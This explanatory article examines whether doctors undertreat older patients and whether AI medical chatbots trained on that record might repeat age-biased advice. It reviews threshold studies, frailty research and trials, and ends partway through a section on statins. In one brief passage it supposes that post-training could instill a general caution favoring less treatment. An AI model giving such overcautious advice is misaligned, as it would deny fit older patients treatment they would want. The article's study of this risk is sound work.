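# Age Bias in AI Medical Recommendations: Whether Models Repeat the Undertreatment of Older Patients

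## What is the concern, and which ideas does it rest on?

An AI system that gives medical recommendations shows age bias when a patient's age changes its advice more than the patient's medical situation warrants. The concern is mainly about older patients, who often receive less treatment than younger people with the same disease. Some of that difference is justified, because older people on average tolerate treatment less well, but some of it is error. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn largely from text that people wrote, including text about what doctors did, so they could repeat that error in their advice.

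Suppose an 82-year-old woman has a treatable cancer. She lives alone, walks to the shops and takes one pill a day for her blood pressure. She tells a chatbot her age and diagnosis and asks whether she should seek treatment or focus on comfort. The chatbot could dwell on her age, describe treatment as hard on people in their eighties and steer her toward comfort care, although she would probably have come through treatment well and gained years of life. It could also make the opposite mistake and recommend the regimen a 55-year-old would get, without asking about her heart, her memory or what she wants from the time she has. That advice could hurt her if her health is worse than her message suggests, or if she would rather stay out of the hospital than live longer.

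### Undertreatment and overtreatment

Undertreatment means withholding a treatment that a patient would want and that would probably do that patient more good than harm. Overtreatment means giving a treatment that the patient would not want or that would probably do that patient more harm than good. Because both definitions depend on the individual, an 82-year-old who declines chemotherapy after a full explanation has not been undertreated, and a reduced dose may be the right treatment for a frail patient.

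Medicine has no standard criteria for overtreatment or undertreatment. DuMontier, Dale and colleagues (2025) write in *Ethics of overtreatment and undertreatment in older adults with cancer* that their earlier review of the cancer literature found none, and that guidelines focused too much on the tumor and too little on the patient's health and preferences. They proposed definitions for cancer patients aged 65 and over. Overtreatment means either treating a cancer that would probably cause no symptoms in the patient's remaining lifetime, or intensively treating a vulnerable patient who would benefit more, on balance, from a gentler treatment. Undertreatment means giving a less intensive therapy to a fit older adult who would benefit more from an intensive one. It also includes failing to treat the patient's other problems, such as poor nutrition or depression, whatever cancer therapy the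 doctor chooses. Doctor and patient decide together what counts as a benefit. DuMontier and colleagues add that the definitions still need validation.

The same researchers then checked their definitions against medical ethics in a Delphi study, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, discuss their disagreements and answer again. Thirteen experts in biomedical ethics from the United States and Canada took part, and 75% agreement counted as consensus. The questions used four principles that doctors learn in training: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (avoid harm), respect for autonomy (let patients decide) and justice (treat people equitably).

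The panel agreed that beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy bear on both overtreatment and undertreatment. Twelve of the 13 panelists accepted that overtreatment can occur when oncologists give too much weight to a therapy's possible benefits and too little to its toxicity. Ten accepted that undertreatment can occur when oncologists do not ask which benefits a patient wants and which risks the patient will take. On justice, eleven agreed that undertreatment can reflect a lack of equitable consideration for older adults who would benefit as much as younger ones. One gave the example of a rule that everyone over 70 gets reduced-dose chemotherapy, which would undertreat people "just based on a number". But the panel never agreed that justice as a whole belongs in the definitions, mainly because it also takes in the other patients who need the same resources.

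The study reports the considered opinion of a small North American group about cancer care. Between rounds, the researchers reworded some questions in ways that made them easier to accept. For instance, they first asked whether a definition reflected a principle, then asked whether the principle was "related to" the definition. The study does not measure how often either error happens. It is more useful for explaining how a well-meaning doctor ends up making one of them.

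Clinical trials have mostly enrolled younger or healthier people, so doctors have to extrapolate to older patients and can end up treating them too much or too little. An oncologist who fears a recurrence more than side effects will tend to prescribe the full regimen. Another assumes that an 82-year-old woman would not want to risk the side effects and, without asking her, prescribes less than she would have chosen. Older patients range from marathon walkers to people who cannot leave bed, so one clinic can make both mistakes. It can even make both with the same patient, by giving chemotherapy without treating the malnutrition that makes it too harsh. A clinic or a chatbot could therefore recommend about the right amount of treatment on average while recommending too much for some patients and too little for others.

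### Age, frailty and the geriatric assessment

Clinical ageism means giving a patient's age more weight in decisions about care than its relevance to prognosis, risk or benefit justifies. Age is relevant to all three, so a doctor who takes it into account is not necessarily ageist. Ageism concerns the reasons for a decision rather than its result, so it can occur without undertreatment, and undertreatment can occur without it. A surgeon who turns a patient away purely for being 82 may by luck have spared that patient a harmful operation. A surgeon who examines a patient carefully but overestimates the danger has undertreated the patient without being ageist. The two often occur together, though. *Geriatric oncology* (2015) describes how misconceptions about what older people can tolerate make milder, lower-risk treatment look more attractive to physicians.

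Doctors use chronological age, the number of years since birth, as a stand-in for function, life expectancy and frailty, which they could assess directly. Function is what a person can do, from washing and dressing to shopping and handling money. Life expectancy is how much longer people of similar age and health live on average. It matters because a treatment that takes years to show a benefit cannot help someone who will die of something else first. Frailty is reduced reserve that makes a person more likely to be harmed by illness or treatment. *Expert consensus to optimize the management of older adult patients* (2023), a set of recommendations on lung cancer, explains that functional reserve falls over the years, so an illness or other stress is more likely to cause complications. Reserve falls at very different speeds in different people, so two patients of the same age can need different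 care.

*Radiation therapy for older patients with brain tumors* (2017) describes the two ends of the range, fit and frail. Fit older adults have few other illnesses, no loss of function and few or none of the typical syndromes of old age, such as delirium, unsteady gait or incontinence. Doctors can generally consider them for the same therapies as younger adults. Frail patients struggle to stay independent, have several chronic conditions and are more vulnerable to the toxic effects of therapy. The woman with the chatbot sounds like a fit patient, though her age alone does not show this.

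Doctors find out by means of a geriatric assessment, a structured review that guides treatment. According to *Geriatric assessment for oncologists* (2015), no single standard version exists, but an assessment generally uses validated tests to cover these areas:

- other illnesses, and the number of medicines the patient takes
- everyday function and physical performance
- nutrition
- cognition, depression and anxiety
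- social support

Each item in the assessment can change the treatment decision. *Disparities in care of older adults of color with cancer* (2024) links poor function to lower survival, surgical complications and hospital stays. It also links other illnesses to toxicity from chemotherapy, and reports that taking many medicines raises the risk of adverse drug reactions. The assessment also finds problems that a doctor can fix before treatment starts. For example, a patient who is losing weight may tolerate chemotherapy after a few weeks with a dietitian. Several cancer societies, including the American Society of Clinical Oncology, recommend the assessment for older patients. The Delphi panel went further and concluded that, in most cases, it is unethical to recommend a cancer treatment to an older adult without some formal assessment of frailty, or before the patient has had a chance to talk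 about goals and preferences.

Frailty is a better guide than age, but whether a patient counts as frail depends partly on how frailty is assessed. In *The early predictive value of frailty for health-related quality of life* (2023), a study of 178 older patients receiving curative chemotherapy, 61.8% counted as frail when the researchers assessed seven areas and 57.9% when they assessed five. Judging a patient to be frail can also lead to undertreatment, just as age can. DuMontier and colleagues warn that doctors may be undertreating patients when they withhold standard treatment based on a general impression of frailty. The risk is greatest when the cancer itself is causing the frailty, since treating the cancer could make the patient stronger.

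A message that gives a chatbot only an age and a diagnosis leaves out nearly everything in the list above. To answer well, the chatbot would have to ask for the missing information, or at least make clear how much depends on it.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers train the model on a very large collection of text, which typically includes web pages, books and scientific articles. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program calculates a penalty. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If that probability was 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; if it was 0.05, the penalty is about 3. The program then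 slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce the penalty, and repeats this process an enormous number of times.

To predict text well, a model has to learn grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal of medicine. But its training penalty depends only on how well it predicted the next word, not on whether a treatment described in the text saved the patient or should never have been given.

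After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore add post-training, which shapes how it responds. They may train it on examples of good answers, then adjust it to give more of the kinds of replies that people or other AI systems grade higher. For medical questions, the graders may be physicians. Post-training can make a model ask about a patient's function before giving advice, or mention that age alone should not determine the advice. It can also introduce the graders' own assumptions about old age, or teach a general caution that happens to favor doing less. Many products also let the model search for documents, so a reply may rest partly on a retrieved guideline.

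None of these steps guarantees a correct answer. Seifert (2026), in *Generative AI in aging societies*, points out that the output is plausible rather than verified, and that its fluent, confident wording can lead people to trust it too much.

### How models reach patients and doctors

About a third of American adults now use chatbots for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 34% used them for at least one of eight health-related reasons, and 22% used them to get information about treatments. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll published in March, found that 32% had used them for health information in the past year. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported in January that more than 40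 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT health questions each day.

Older people use chatbots less than younger people do. In the Pew survey, 17% of people aged 65 and over used them, compared with 44% of adults under 30. Use among older people is still not negligible. AARP, an American organization for people over 50, found in February 2026 that 41% of the over-50s who use AI had already asked it a health question. A son or daughter may also ask on their behalf.

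AI advice may be more likely to reach an 82-year-old patient through a doctor than directly. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80% of 1,692 physicians reported using AI in their work, double the share in 2023, and nearly 40% used it to summarize research and standards of care. The largest study so far followed some 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026), monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of the queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, while only 14% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about matters outside their own specialty,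 where they are less able to notice a bad answer. The researchers measured use, not accuracy, and three of them work for OpenEvidence, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary on the study.

### Three claims in a chain

The hypothesis that ties medicine's past to the chatbot's answer consists of three claims:

1. Doctors undertreat older patients.
2. The text from which models learn records that undertreatment.
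3. Models repeat it as advice.

Geriatricians have raised roughly this concern. In *Age-friendly AI*, a report on a conference about AI and the care of older adults, Cudjoe, Feemster and colleagues (2025) write that ageism exists in American health care and that the data used to train language models may contain it. They give this as a reason to design AI carefully and do not test it.

The concern rests on the claims that older patients are undertreated, that the text models learn from reflects this, and that models repeat it in their recommendations. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one could be false even if the others are true. Lower treatment rates among older patients do not prove undertreatment, since some of those patients were frail and some declined treatment. To show an error, researchers have to compare people of similar health and similar wishes. Undertreatment in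 hospitals might also be only faintly reflected in the training text, which contains guidelines and articles against ageism as well as descriptions of ordinary practice. And a model could learn the pattern without repeating it, if post-training taught it to ask about fitness first, so only tests of its answers can show whether it does.

Such tests cannot by themselves show where a model's age bias came from. A model that recommends less treatment at 82 than at 62, with every other detail unchanged, may have learned to do so from doctors' decisions, from stereotypes of old age in novels and newspapers, or from graders who preferred cautious replies during post-training. Seifert cites a review which found that age bias can enter AI systems through design, modeling and deployment as well as through data. The source matters because a developer who blamed medical records for a bias that arose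 in post-training would try to correct the wrong thing.

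## Are older patients undertreated by doctors?

Some older patients are undertreated. The clearest evidence is that doctors treat people who have just turned 70 or 80 less often than people slightly younger, although health hardly changes over so short a time. The overall rate of undertreatment is unknown because most studies compare wide age ranges and do not measure frailty, so they cannot show whether doctors had good reason to withhold treatment.

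### The breadth of the evidence

Chang, Kannoth and colleagues (2020), in *Global reach of ageism on older persons’ health*, carried out the broadest review of the subject. They screened 13,691 papers, followed up reference lists and ended with 422 studies of ageism and the health of people aged 50 and over. Of these, 149 dealt with access to health care and treatment. The reviewers report that age affected who got care in 84.6% of the 149, or about 126 studies, and in 63.0% of the 545 separate associations that those studies tested. (Their table lists 141 significant studies, which would be 94.6%, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.)

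A count like this shows that age differences in care occur in many places and specialties. The percentage overstates the strength of this evidence, because a study counted as positive if just one of its associations was statistically significant. A researcher who tested ten unrelated outcomes would find at least one false result against older patients about one time in five. Chance cannot explain the whole pattern, because it would also produce results in the other direction, and the reviewers found none. But they searched for terms such as "ageism" and "age discrimination", so they would probably have missed a study of older patients who got too much treatment.

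The count also doesn't measure how large the differences are, and the outcomes varied too much for Chang and colleagues to combine them into one estimate. One of the included studies comes closer than most to showing undertreatment. Among its 9,105 hospital patients, staff withheld life-sustaining treatment more often from older people, even when the researchers accounted for prognosis and the patients' own preferences.

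To rule out differences in health, some researchers give doctors written cases that are identical except for the patient's age. In several studies that Chang and colleagues cite, medical students and residents were more likely to deny treatment to older breast cancer patients than to younger ones with matching histories. In *A Randomised Controlled Experimental Study on the Influence of Patient Age*, 121 general practitioners read about patients with identical symptoms of depression. They questioned the need for treatment more when the patient was old, although treatment works just as well in older people.

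A doctor who reads a short case may reasonably assume that an older patient is frailer or will die sooner. *Variation in physician recommendations, knowledge and perceived roles* addressed part of this problem by stating the prognosis and varying it separately from age. Physicians still recommended life-extending treatment more often to younger patients. However, written cases measure attitudes, and doctors may treat real patients differently. They may also be poor judges of their own habits. In *Cancer physicians' attitude towards treatment of the elderly cancer patient*, a survey of 57 doctors, 41 said they would be less inclined to treat older patients, but only three named age as the most important factor in their decisions.

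### Treatment on either side of a birthday

Threshold tests compare real treatment decisions for patients just below and just above a given age, such as 80. In a large group, average health at 79 years and 50 weeks is almost the same as at 80 years and 2 weeks. Researchers do not have to measure frailty, because frail patients should be about equally common on both sides of the birthday. If doctors were responding only to health, treatment rates would fall gradually with age. A sudden drop at the birthday means that doctors, patients or written rules responded to age itself.

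The usual explanation for such a drop is left-digit bias, the tendency to judge a number by its first digit, which makes $4.99 look much cheaper than $5.00. Shurtz (2022), in *Heuristic thinking in the workplace*, expresses it as a formula:

perceived age = 10 × (first digit) + (1 − θ) × (remaining years and months)

Here θ measures the doctor's inattention, from 0 when the doctor notices the exact age to 1 when the doctor notices only the decade. At θ = 0.5, the doctor perceives a patient who is almost 80 as about 75, then as 80 a few weeks later, after the birthday. Perceived age jumps by 10θ years at a round birthday, or five years in this case, whereas an ordinary birthday adds only half a year. To estimate the effect on treatment, researchers often use a regression discontinuity analysis, which fits a curve of treatment against age on each side of the round birthday and measures the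 gap between the two curves at that birthday.

Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery*, studied patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, who entered the hospital with a heart attack within two weeks of their 80th birthday. Surgeons performed a bypass on 7.0% of those who arrived before the birthday (308 of 4,426) and 5.3% of those who arrived after it (265 of 5,036). The difference was 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.7 to 2.7. The bypass rate was almost a quarter lower after the birthday, although guidelines gave no reason to operate less at 80. The researchers found no similar drop at 77, 78, 79, 81, 82 or 83.

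Deaths within 30 days rose from 17.7% before the birthday to 19.8% after it, an increase of 2.1 points (interval 0.5 to 3.7). The 1.7-point fall in surgery cannot explain all of this increase, even if every patient who missed an operation died as a result. Chance may have enlarged the gap, or doctors may have held back other treatments. In a news report on the study, Emery adds that the gap in deaths had faded after a year, and that the researchers did not check whether patients got stents, small metal tubes that hold an artery open, instead of surgery.

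George Tolis, a cardiac surgeon who appears in PBS's *How the psychology of a $4.99 price tag*, doubted that the analysis was detailed enough for him to know whether he should worry. Another reason for caution is that about 14% more patients entered the data after the birthday than before it, which should not happen if the birthday changes only how doctors see the patient. However, the two groups looked similar in their recorded characteristics.

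### Radiotherapy at 69 and 70

Wesley Talcott, a radiation oncologist, and colleagues at Yale did a much larger study in 2023. They used American records from 2004 to 2017 on more than 500,000 women who had undergone a lumpectomy, an operation that removes a breast tumor and leaves the rest of the breast. The main result comes from 160,990 of these women. According to Healio's *Age bias found in adjuvant therapy recommendations for women* (2023), they had high-risk tumors and were suitable candidates for radiotherapy, which lowers the chance that the cancer returns. Doctors recommended radiotherapy to between 90% and 92% of women aged 50 to 69, and to 81% of women aged 70.

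After adjustment, the odds of a recommendation at 70 were 0.47 times the odds at 69, with an interval of 0.39 to 0.57. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds therefore fell by 53%, though Yale Cancer Center's *Study Finds Large Gap in Breast Cancer Treatment Recommendations* (2023) incorrectly describes women of 70 as 53% less likely to get a recommendation. The share of women without a recommendation roughly doubled, from at most 10% to 19%. The odds of receiving radiotherapy were 39% lower at 70.

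MDedge's *Radiotherapy for early breast cancer* reports that the researchers adjusted for factors including other illnesses, insurance, local income, distance from the hospital and features of the tumor. They also compared every pair of neighboring ages from 50 to 80. Inside Precision Medicine's *Large treatment gap found in breast cancer patients* reports that only the step from 69 to 70 stood out for both radiotherapy and endocrine therapy, which uses drugs to block the hormones some tumors need. So many comparisons make a false alarm more likely, but the researchers used 99.8% intervals, which are much stricter than the usual 95%, according to Lynch (2023) in *Slight Differences in Patient Age May Lead to Different Treatment Recommendations*. The effect on endocrine therapy was small, with an odds ratio of 0.86 (0.74 to 0.99) among 394,946 women with hormone-sensitive tumors.

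*Established and new horizons in radiotherapy for breast cancer* traces the age cutoff of 70 to a trial that tested leaving out radiotherapy in women aged 70 and over who had small tumors with estrogen receptors. American guidelines adopted that cutoff for this low-risk group. The women in Talcott's radiotherapy group had more dangerous tumors, so doctors seem to have applied a sound rule to patients it was not meant for.

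Talcott told MDedge that the results do not mean doctors should treat more women over 70. A jump shows that similar patients got different care, but not which of them got the right care. Doctors might have been overtreating women of 69, although that is less likely here because radiotherapy was the standard of care for high-risk disease at both ages. But the data did not include doctors' reasons.

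### Chemotherapy at 79 and 80

The evidence on pancreatic cancer is newer and less certain. *Age-Based Left-Digit Bias in the Treatment of Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma* (Luo, Ozed-Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,718 American patients aged 79 with 2,586 aged 80, all with cancer that had not spread to distant organs. Among the 79-year-olds, 50.3% received chemotherapy, compared with 45.1% of the 80-year-olds (adjusted odds ratio 0.79, 0.70 to 0.89). The odds ratio was almost the same, 0.77, among patients with few or no other illnesses.

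When the researchers fitted curves on both sides of 80, they found a drop of 4.7 points, and no significant break at 60 or 70. The drop was highly significant when they fitted straight lines (p < 0.001), but not significant when they used a method that assumes less about the shape of the curves (p = 0.09). Because the records give age only in whole years, the groups just below and above 80 were about a year apart on average, so ordinary aging accounts for part of the gap. The share of patients who got no treatment rose by two points from 78 to 79, four points from 79 to 80 and two points from 80 to 81, so the rise at 80 was only about two points larger than in the years before and after.

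Patients' own decisions may explain some of the excess. Luo and colleagues report that 14% of those aged 79 refused chemotherapy, compared with 18% of those aged 80. Turning 80 may change how people think about their future, or doctors may present chemotherapy less favorably to someone in their eighties. Rates of surgery, radiotherapy and survival did not differ between the groups. The similar survival is weak evidence about whether the missing chemotherapy mattered, because a five-point difference in its use would barely change average survival for the whole group.

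### When the birthday matters

Doctors may rely more on round-number ages when they know less about the patient. Shurtz studied clinics in the Jerusalem area, where patients usually see their regular doctor but sometimes see an unfamiliar one when they need care at short notice. In 25,695 visits to regular doctors, round birthdays made no clear difference. In 7,098 visits to unfamiliar doctors, use of blood tests, urine tests and X-rays was 4.5 points higher in the month after a round birthday than in the month before. Here the birthday led to more care, because doctors tend to examine older patients more thoroughly. But Shurtz notes that the difference between the two kinds of visit is not highly significant.

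The effect does not appear everywhere. Suzuki, Mizuno and colleagues (2024), in *Left-digit bias in out-hospital cardiac arrest*, examined 384,200 cardiac arrests in Japan witnessed by a family member. They found no jump at ages 60, 70, 80 or 90 in what relatives, paramedics or doctors did to revive the patient. At 80, doctors' use of advanced life support changed by an estimated 0.1 points, with an interval from a 1.1-point fall to a 1.5-point rise. They note that earlier studies found left-digit bias in decisions about gallbladder surgery, kidney transplants and prostate surgery, but not in resuscitation inside hospitals. They suggest that the bias has less influence when people must act at once than when they have hours or days to choose.

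Threshold tests, which researchers can also run on AI models, are good at detecting an error but poor at measuring its size. If doctors became steadily more overcautious as patients aged from 70 to 90, the curve of treatment by age would have no break and the test would miss the error. Researchers need cohort studies to examine the whole range of ages.

### Treatment rates across the age range

*Epidemiology of cancer in older adults* (Bastiaannet and Pilleron, 2025) reviewed 102 studies of solid tumors, most of which followed a defined group of patients at a single hospital. The older patients were, the less likely they were to be treated, whatever the cancer, treatment or country, and the differences were largest over age 80. Among British patients who had surgery for colon cancer, 59.1% of those under 60 went on to chemotherapy, compared with 4.8% of those aged 80 and over. In a German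 study of lung cancer, 4.4% of patients up to age 65 received no treatment, compared with 54.7% of those aged 85 and over.

Bastiaannet and Pilleron also found that older patients whom doctors had selected for treatment generally did about as well as younger ones. One exception was a large Australian study of bowel cancer surgery, in which 3.3% of colon cancer patients aged 80 and over died within 30 days, compared with 0.9% of younger patients. Doctors choose the fittest older patients for treatment, so those they passed over might not do as well if they were treated.

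Three cohort studies tried to separate the effects of age from those of illness. Hjorth, Vandraas and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-HER2 treatment in everyday practice*, studied 3,526 Norwegian women whose breast tumors had high levels of HER2, a protein that certain drugs target. Aromaa-Häyhä, Auvinen and colleagues (2026), in *Nonadherence to changing guidelines in early breast cancer over two decades*, reviewed the records of 803 Finnish women diagnosed with early breast cancer between 1992 and 2011. Mohr, Zeid and colleagues (2026), in *Age-related differences in the intake of heart failure therapy*, compared the medicines of 1,741 people with heart failure in MyoVasc, a German study.

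| Study | Outcome | Ages compared | Ratio (95% interval) | Adjusted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hjorth and colleagues | Received anti-HER2 drugs | 75–84 vs. under 55 | 0.59 (0.53–0.65) | Tumor, income, education, region, other illnesses, number of medicines, hospital contacts |
| Aromaa-Häyhä and colleagues | Did not receive the drug treatment in the guideline | 70 and over vs. 50–69 | 1.86 (1.22–2.84) | Tumor, period of diagnosis |
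| Mohr and colleagues | Took aldosterone antagonists | 70 and over vs. under 70 | 0.53 (0.44–0.63) | Sex, heart risk factors, other illnesses, kidney function |
| Mohr and colleagues | Took beta-blockers | 70 and over vs. under 70 | 0.93 (0.88–0.99) | Sex, heart risk factors, other illnesses |

In Norway, use of anti-HER2 drugs fell from 83% at ages 70 to 74 to 60% at 75 to 79, and to 8% from age 90. Cost is an unlikely reason, since the state pays for cancer care. But until mid-2013, Norwegian guidelines did not routinely recommend drug treatment after surgery for women over 75, so some doctors were following the guidelines. Hjorth and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis of only the women diagnosed from 2015 onward who had a clear reason for treatment, no illness recorded on the study's index and fewer than eight medicines. The ratio for ages 75 to 84 rose from 0.59 to 0.75 (0.66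 to 0.85), so age still made a difference, but the gap was more than a third smaller.

The Finnish figure needs more careful interpretation because the researchers counted any failure to give what the guideline recommended as undertreatment. By that measure, doctors undertreated 22% of women aged 70 and over and 11% of those aged 50 to 69. Some of these departures from the guideline were probably good decisions. Over the two decades, the share of patients for whom the guidelines recommended drug treatment grew from 43.8% to 98.9%, and Aromaa-Häyhä and colleagues stress that the underlying trials apply to only some real patients. They also did not adjust for other illnesses.

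One result in the heart failure study is hard to attribute to caution. Weak kidneys are a common reason to avoid aldosterone antagonists, and older people tend to have weaker kidneys, so adjusting for kidney function should have narrowed the age gap in the drugs' use. Instead, the gap widened, with the ratio falling from 0.64 to 0.53. Severe frailty was probably rare among the participants, since they were well enough to attend a five-hour examination. However, Mohr and colleagues had no direct measure of frailty, and older participants were already taking more medicines, an average of 6.5 compared with 4.7.

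### Pain relief without an age gap

Not every study finds that older patients are undertreated. *Older Age Does Not Predict Inadequate Pain Management in Cancer Patients* (Donati, Galietta et al., 2025) reports on ARISE, a study in 13 Italian radiotherapy departments. The researchers asked patients to rate their pain and recorded the strongest type of painkiller each one was taking. They scored both from 0 to 3 and subtracted the pain score from the drug score. Any negative result counted as inadequate treatment. For example, a patient with severe pain (3) who took only a mild painkiller (1) scored −2.

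Of the 1,353 patients in pain, 42% had a negative score, which indicates inadequate treatment, but age made no relevant difference. When the cancer caused the pain, treatment was inadequate for 35.6% of patients aged 65 and over and 32.7% of younger patients. When the pain had another cause, treatment was inadequate for 71.3% of older patients and 78.7% of younger ones. The cause of the pain, the aim of the radiotherapy and the region made a far larger difference than age.

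ARISE has an advantage over the cancer-drug and heart-drug cohorts because it compares each patient's treatment with that patient's own report of need. But its score ignores doses, and the researchers did not calculate in advance how many patients they would need to detect an age difference. They also excluded people whose psychiatric or neurosensory impairments could interfere with consent or data collection. This probably removed many patients with dementia, whose pain may be the easiest for doctors to miss.

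Other evidence also suggests that the age gap depends on the treatment. In the Norwegian cohort, use of hormonal therapy did not clearly differ by age. *Age-related patterns of care*, an earlier study of 746 women with early breast cancer in Minnesota, found that age did not affect the use of hormonal therapy when the cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Gaps are often larger for harsher treatments such as chemotherapy. Doctors could produce this pattern by sensibly protecting frail patients or by overestimating the risks for everyone over a certain age.

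### Why missing frailty data matters

The adjustments in these cohorts rely mostly on lists of diagnoses and medicines, which miss a good deal of frailty. For example, a woman with no recorded illness may still be unable to climb a flight of stairs. If this unrecorded frailty is more common among older patients, its effect on treatment looks like an effect of age.

Differences in frailty can produce a large gap in treatment rates between age groups even when doctors give no weight to age. Suppose that 10% of 60-year-olds and 40% of 80-year-olds with a certain cancer are frail, and that the treatment helps most fit patients but harms most frail ones. Doctors at one hospital assess everyone and treat 90% of fit patients and 30% of frail ones, whatever their age. They therefore treat 84% of the 60-year-olds and 66% of the 80-year-olds, a ratio of 0.79, which is close to the Norwegian result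 of 0.75.

At a second hospital, doctors ignore frailty and decide whom to treat by age alone. They also treat 84% of the 60-year-olds and 66% of the 80-year-olds, so a researcher without frailty data could not tell the two hospitals apart. But among every 100 patients aged 80, the second hospital makes both kinds of error more often, leaving about 20 fit people untreated, compared with 6 at the first, and treating about 26 frail people, compared with 12.

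Comparing survival does not settle whether older patients are undertreated. In the pancreatic cancer study, patients who had chemotherapy were about 16% less likely to die at any given time than those who did not, but doctors tend to give chemotherapy to stronger patients, who would have lived longer anyway. Luo and colleagues excluded everyone who died within three months, which removes some of the sickest patients but not the larger number who were merely frail. Few of these datasets also record whether a patient declined treatment, and fewer still record what the doctor had said beforehand.

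To separate undertreatment from tailored care, researchers need a geriatric assessment done before the treatment decision, but many patients never have one. Hjorth and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than half of breast cancer patients over 70 had been assessed. They also cite a study of 46 patients with HER2-positive breast cancer that did include assessments. In that study, 67% of patients classed as fit received anti-HER2 drugs, compared with 58% of those classed as unfit. With so few patients the figures are rough, but they suggest that fitness had little influence on who received the drugs.

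## When is less treatment the right treatment for an older patient?

Less treatment is right when the fuller treatment would probably do a patient more harm than good, or when the patient does not want it. Older people have more strokes and heart attacks, so preventive treatment can help them more, but they also suffer more side effects and have fewer years in which to benefit. In trials, blood pressure drugs saved lives after 80, while radiotherapy after surgery for small breast tumors did not help women over 70 live longer.

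### How benefit and harm add up

A patient's baseline risk is the chance of a bad event, such as a heart attack, over a stated time without treatment. The relative effect is the share of that risk that the treatment removes. Multiplying the two gives the absolute gain, and subtracting the harm gives the net gain:

net gain = (baseline risk × relative reduction) − risk of serious harm

In this invented example, a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a quarter, and its serious side effects are twice as common at 80 as at 55.

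| Invented patient | Five-year risk without the drug | Gain | Harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 | 4% | 1 point | 1 point | 0 |
| Aged 80, fit | 16% | 4 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| Aged 80, frail, likely to die before the benefit begins | 16%, if the patient lived that long | 0 | 2 points | −2 points |

The fit 80-year-old gains more than the 55-year-old despite the greater harm. Withholding the drug from everyone over 80 because of its side effects would undertreat that patient, but prescribing it to all of them because of their high risk would overtreat the frail one.

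The calculation gives a heart attack and a serious side effect equal weight. A patient who considers the side effect twice as bad as the heart attack would count the harm as 4 points, which cancels the gain, and could reasonably refuse the drug. It also assumes that the drug reduces risk by the same proportion at every age, which only a trial can confirm.

The frail patient gains nothing because of competing causes of death, meaning other illnesses that kill before the event the drug would have prevented. How much these matter depends on the treatment's time to benefit, which is how long it takes to help a stated number of patients, such as one in 100. Cancer screening has a long time to benefit because it finds tumors that might not cause trouble for years. *Cancer Surgery in the Elderly* (Kowdley, Merchant and colleagues, 2012) cites American Cancer Society advice to stop prostate screening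 once a man's life expectancy falls below 10 years, and to consider his overall health as well as his age. It also describes a computer model in which continuing mammograms from age 70 to 79 added an average of only 2.4 days of life per woman. The modelers thought that screening after 79 might be reasonable for the quarter of women with the longest life expectancy. By that reasoning, a healthy woman of 80 may have more to gain from a mammogram than a very sick woman of 70.

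### Blood pressure drugs after 80

Doctors once had good reason to hesitate over blood pressure drugs for very old people. *Treatment of Hypertension in Patients 80 Years of Age or Older* (Beckett, Peters and colleagues, 2008) describes an earlier analysis of several trials combined, in which treatment after age 80 cut strokes by 36%, but deaths were 14% higher, an increase just short of statistical significance.

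In their own trial, HYVET, by contrast, fewer people died with treatment. They gave 3,845 people aged 80 and over, all with a systolic pressure of at least 160, either a diuretic or a placebo, and added a second drug or placebo where necessary. Over a median of 1.8 years, 196 of the 1,933 people on treatment died, compared with 235 of the 1,912 on placebo. The death rate was 21% lower with treatment (interval 4% to 35%), and the heart failure rate was 64% lower. The stroke rate was 30% lower, which narrowly missed significance. People on treatment also had fewer serious adverse events.

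Patients in HYVET had a high baseline risk and began to benefit within the first year. Treating 40 of them for two years prevented about one death. Their strokes were also more often fatal than those in an earlier European trial (57.5% versus 28.9%).

The true benefit may be a little smaller. The researchers stopped the trial early because the results looked so good, and stopping for that reason tends to inflate the measured benefit. The reduction in strokes was 41% at that point and 30% once all the data were in. Participants were also healthier than most people their age. Beckett and colleagues excluded anyone with dementia or a need for nursing care, and they warn that applying the results to frailer patients would be premature.

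### Starting and stopping statins

The results of STAREE, the first large trial of cholesterol-lowering statins in healthy people over 70, came out in August 2026. Researchers gave atorvastatin or a placebo to 9,971 Australians aged 70 and over without cardiovascular disease, diabetes or dementia, and followed them for a median of 5.9 years. According to The Medical Republic's *Statins deliver for the over-70s*, 297 people on the statin had a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, compared with 412 on placebo. The rate was 30% lower with the statin, and the benefit looked similar at 70 to 74 and at 75 and over. The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026) reports that 37 people would need treatment to prevent one event.

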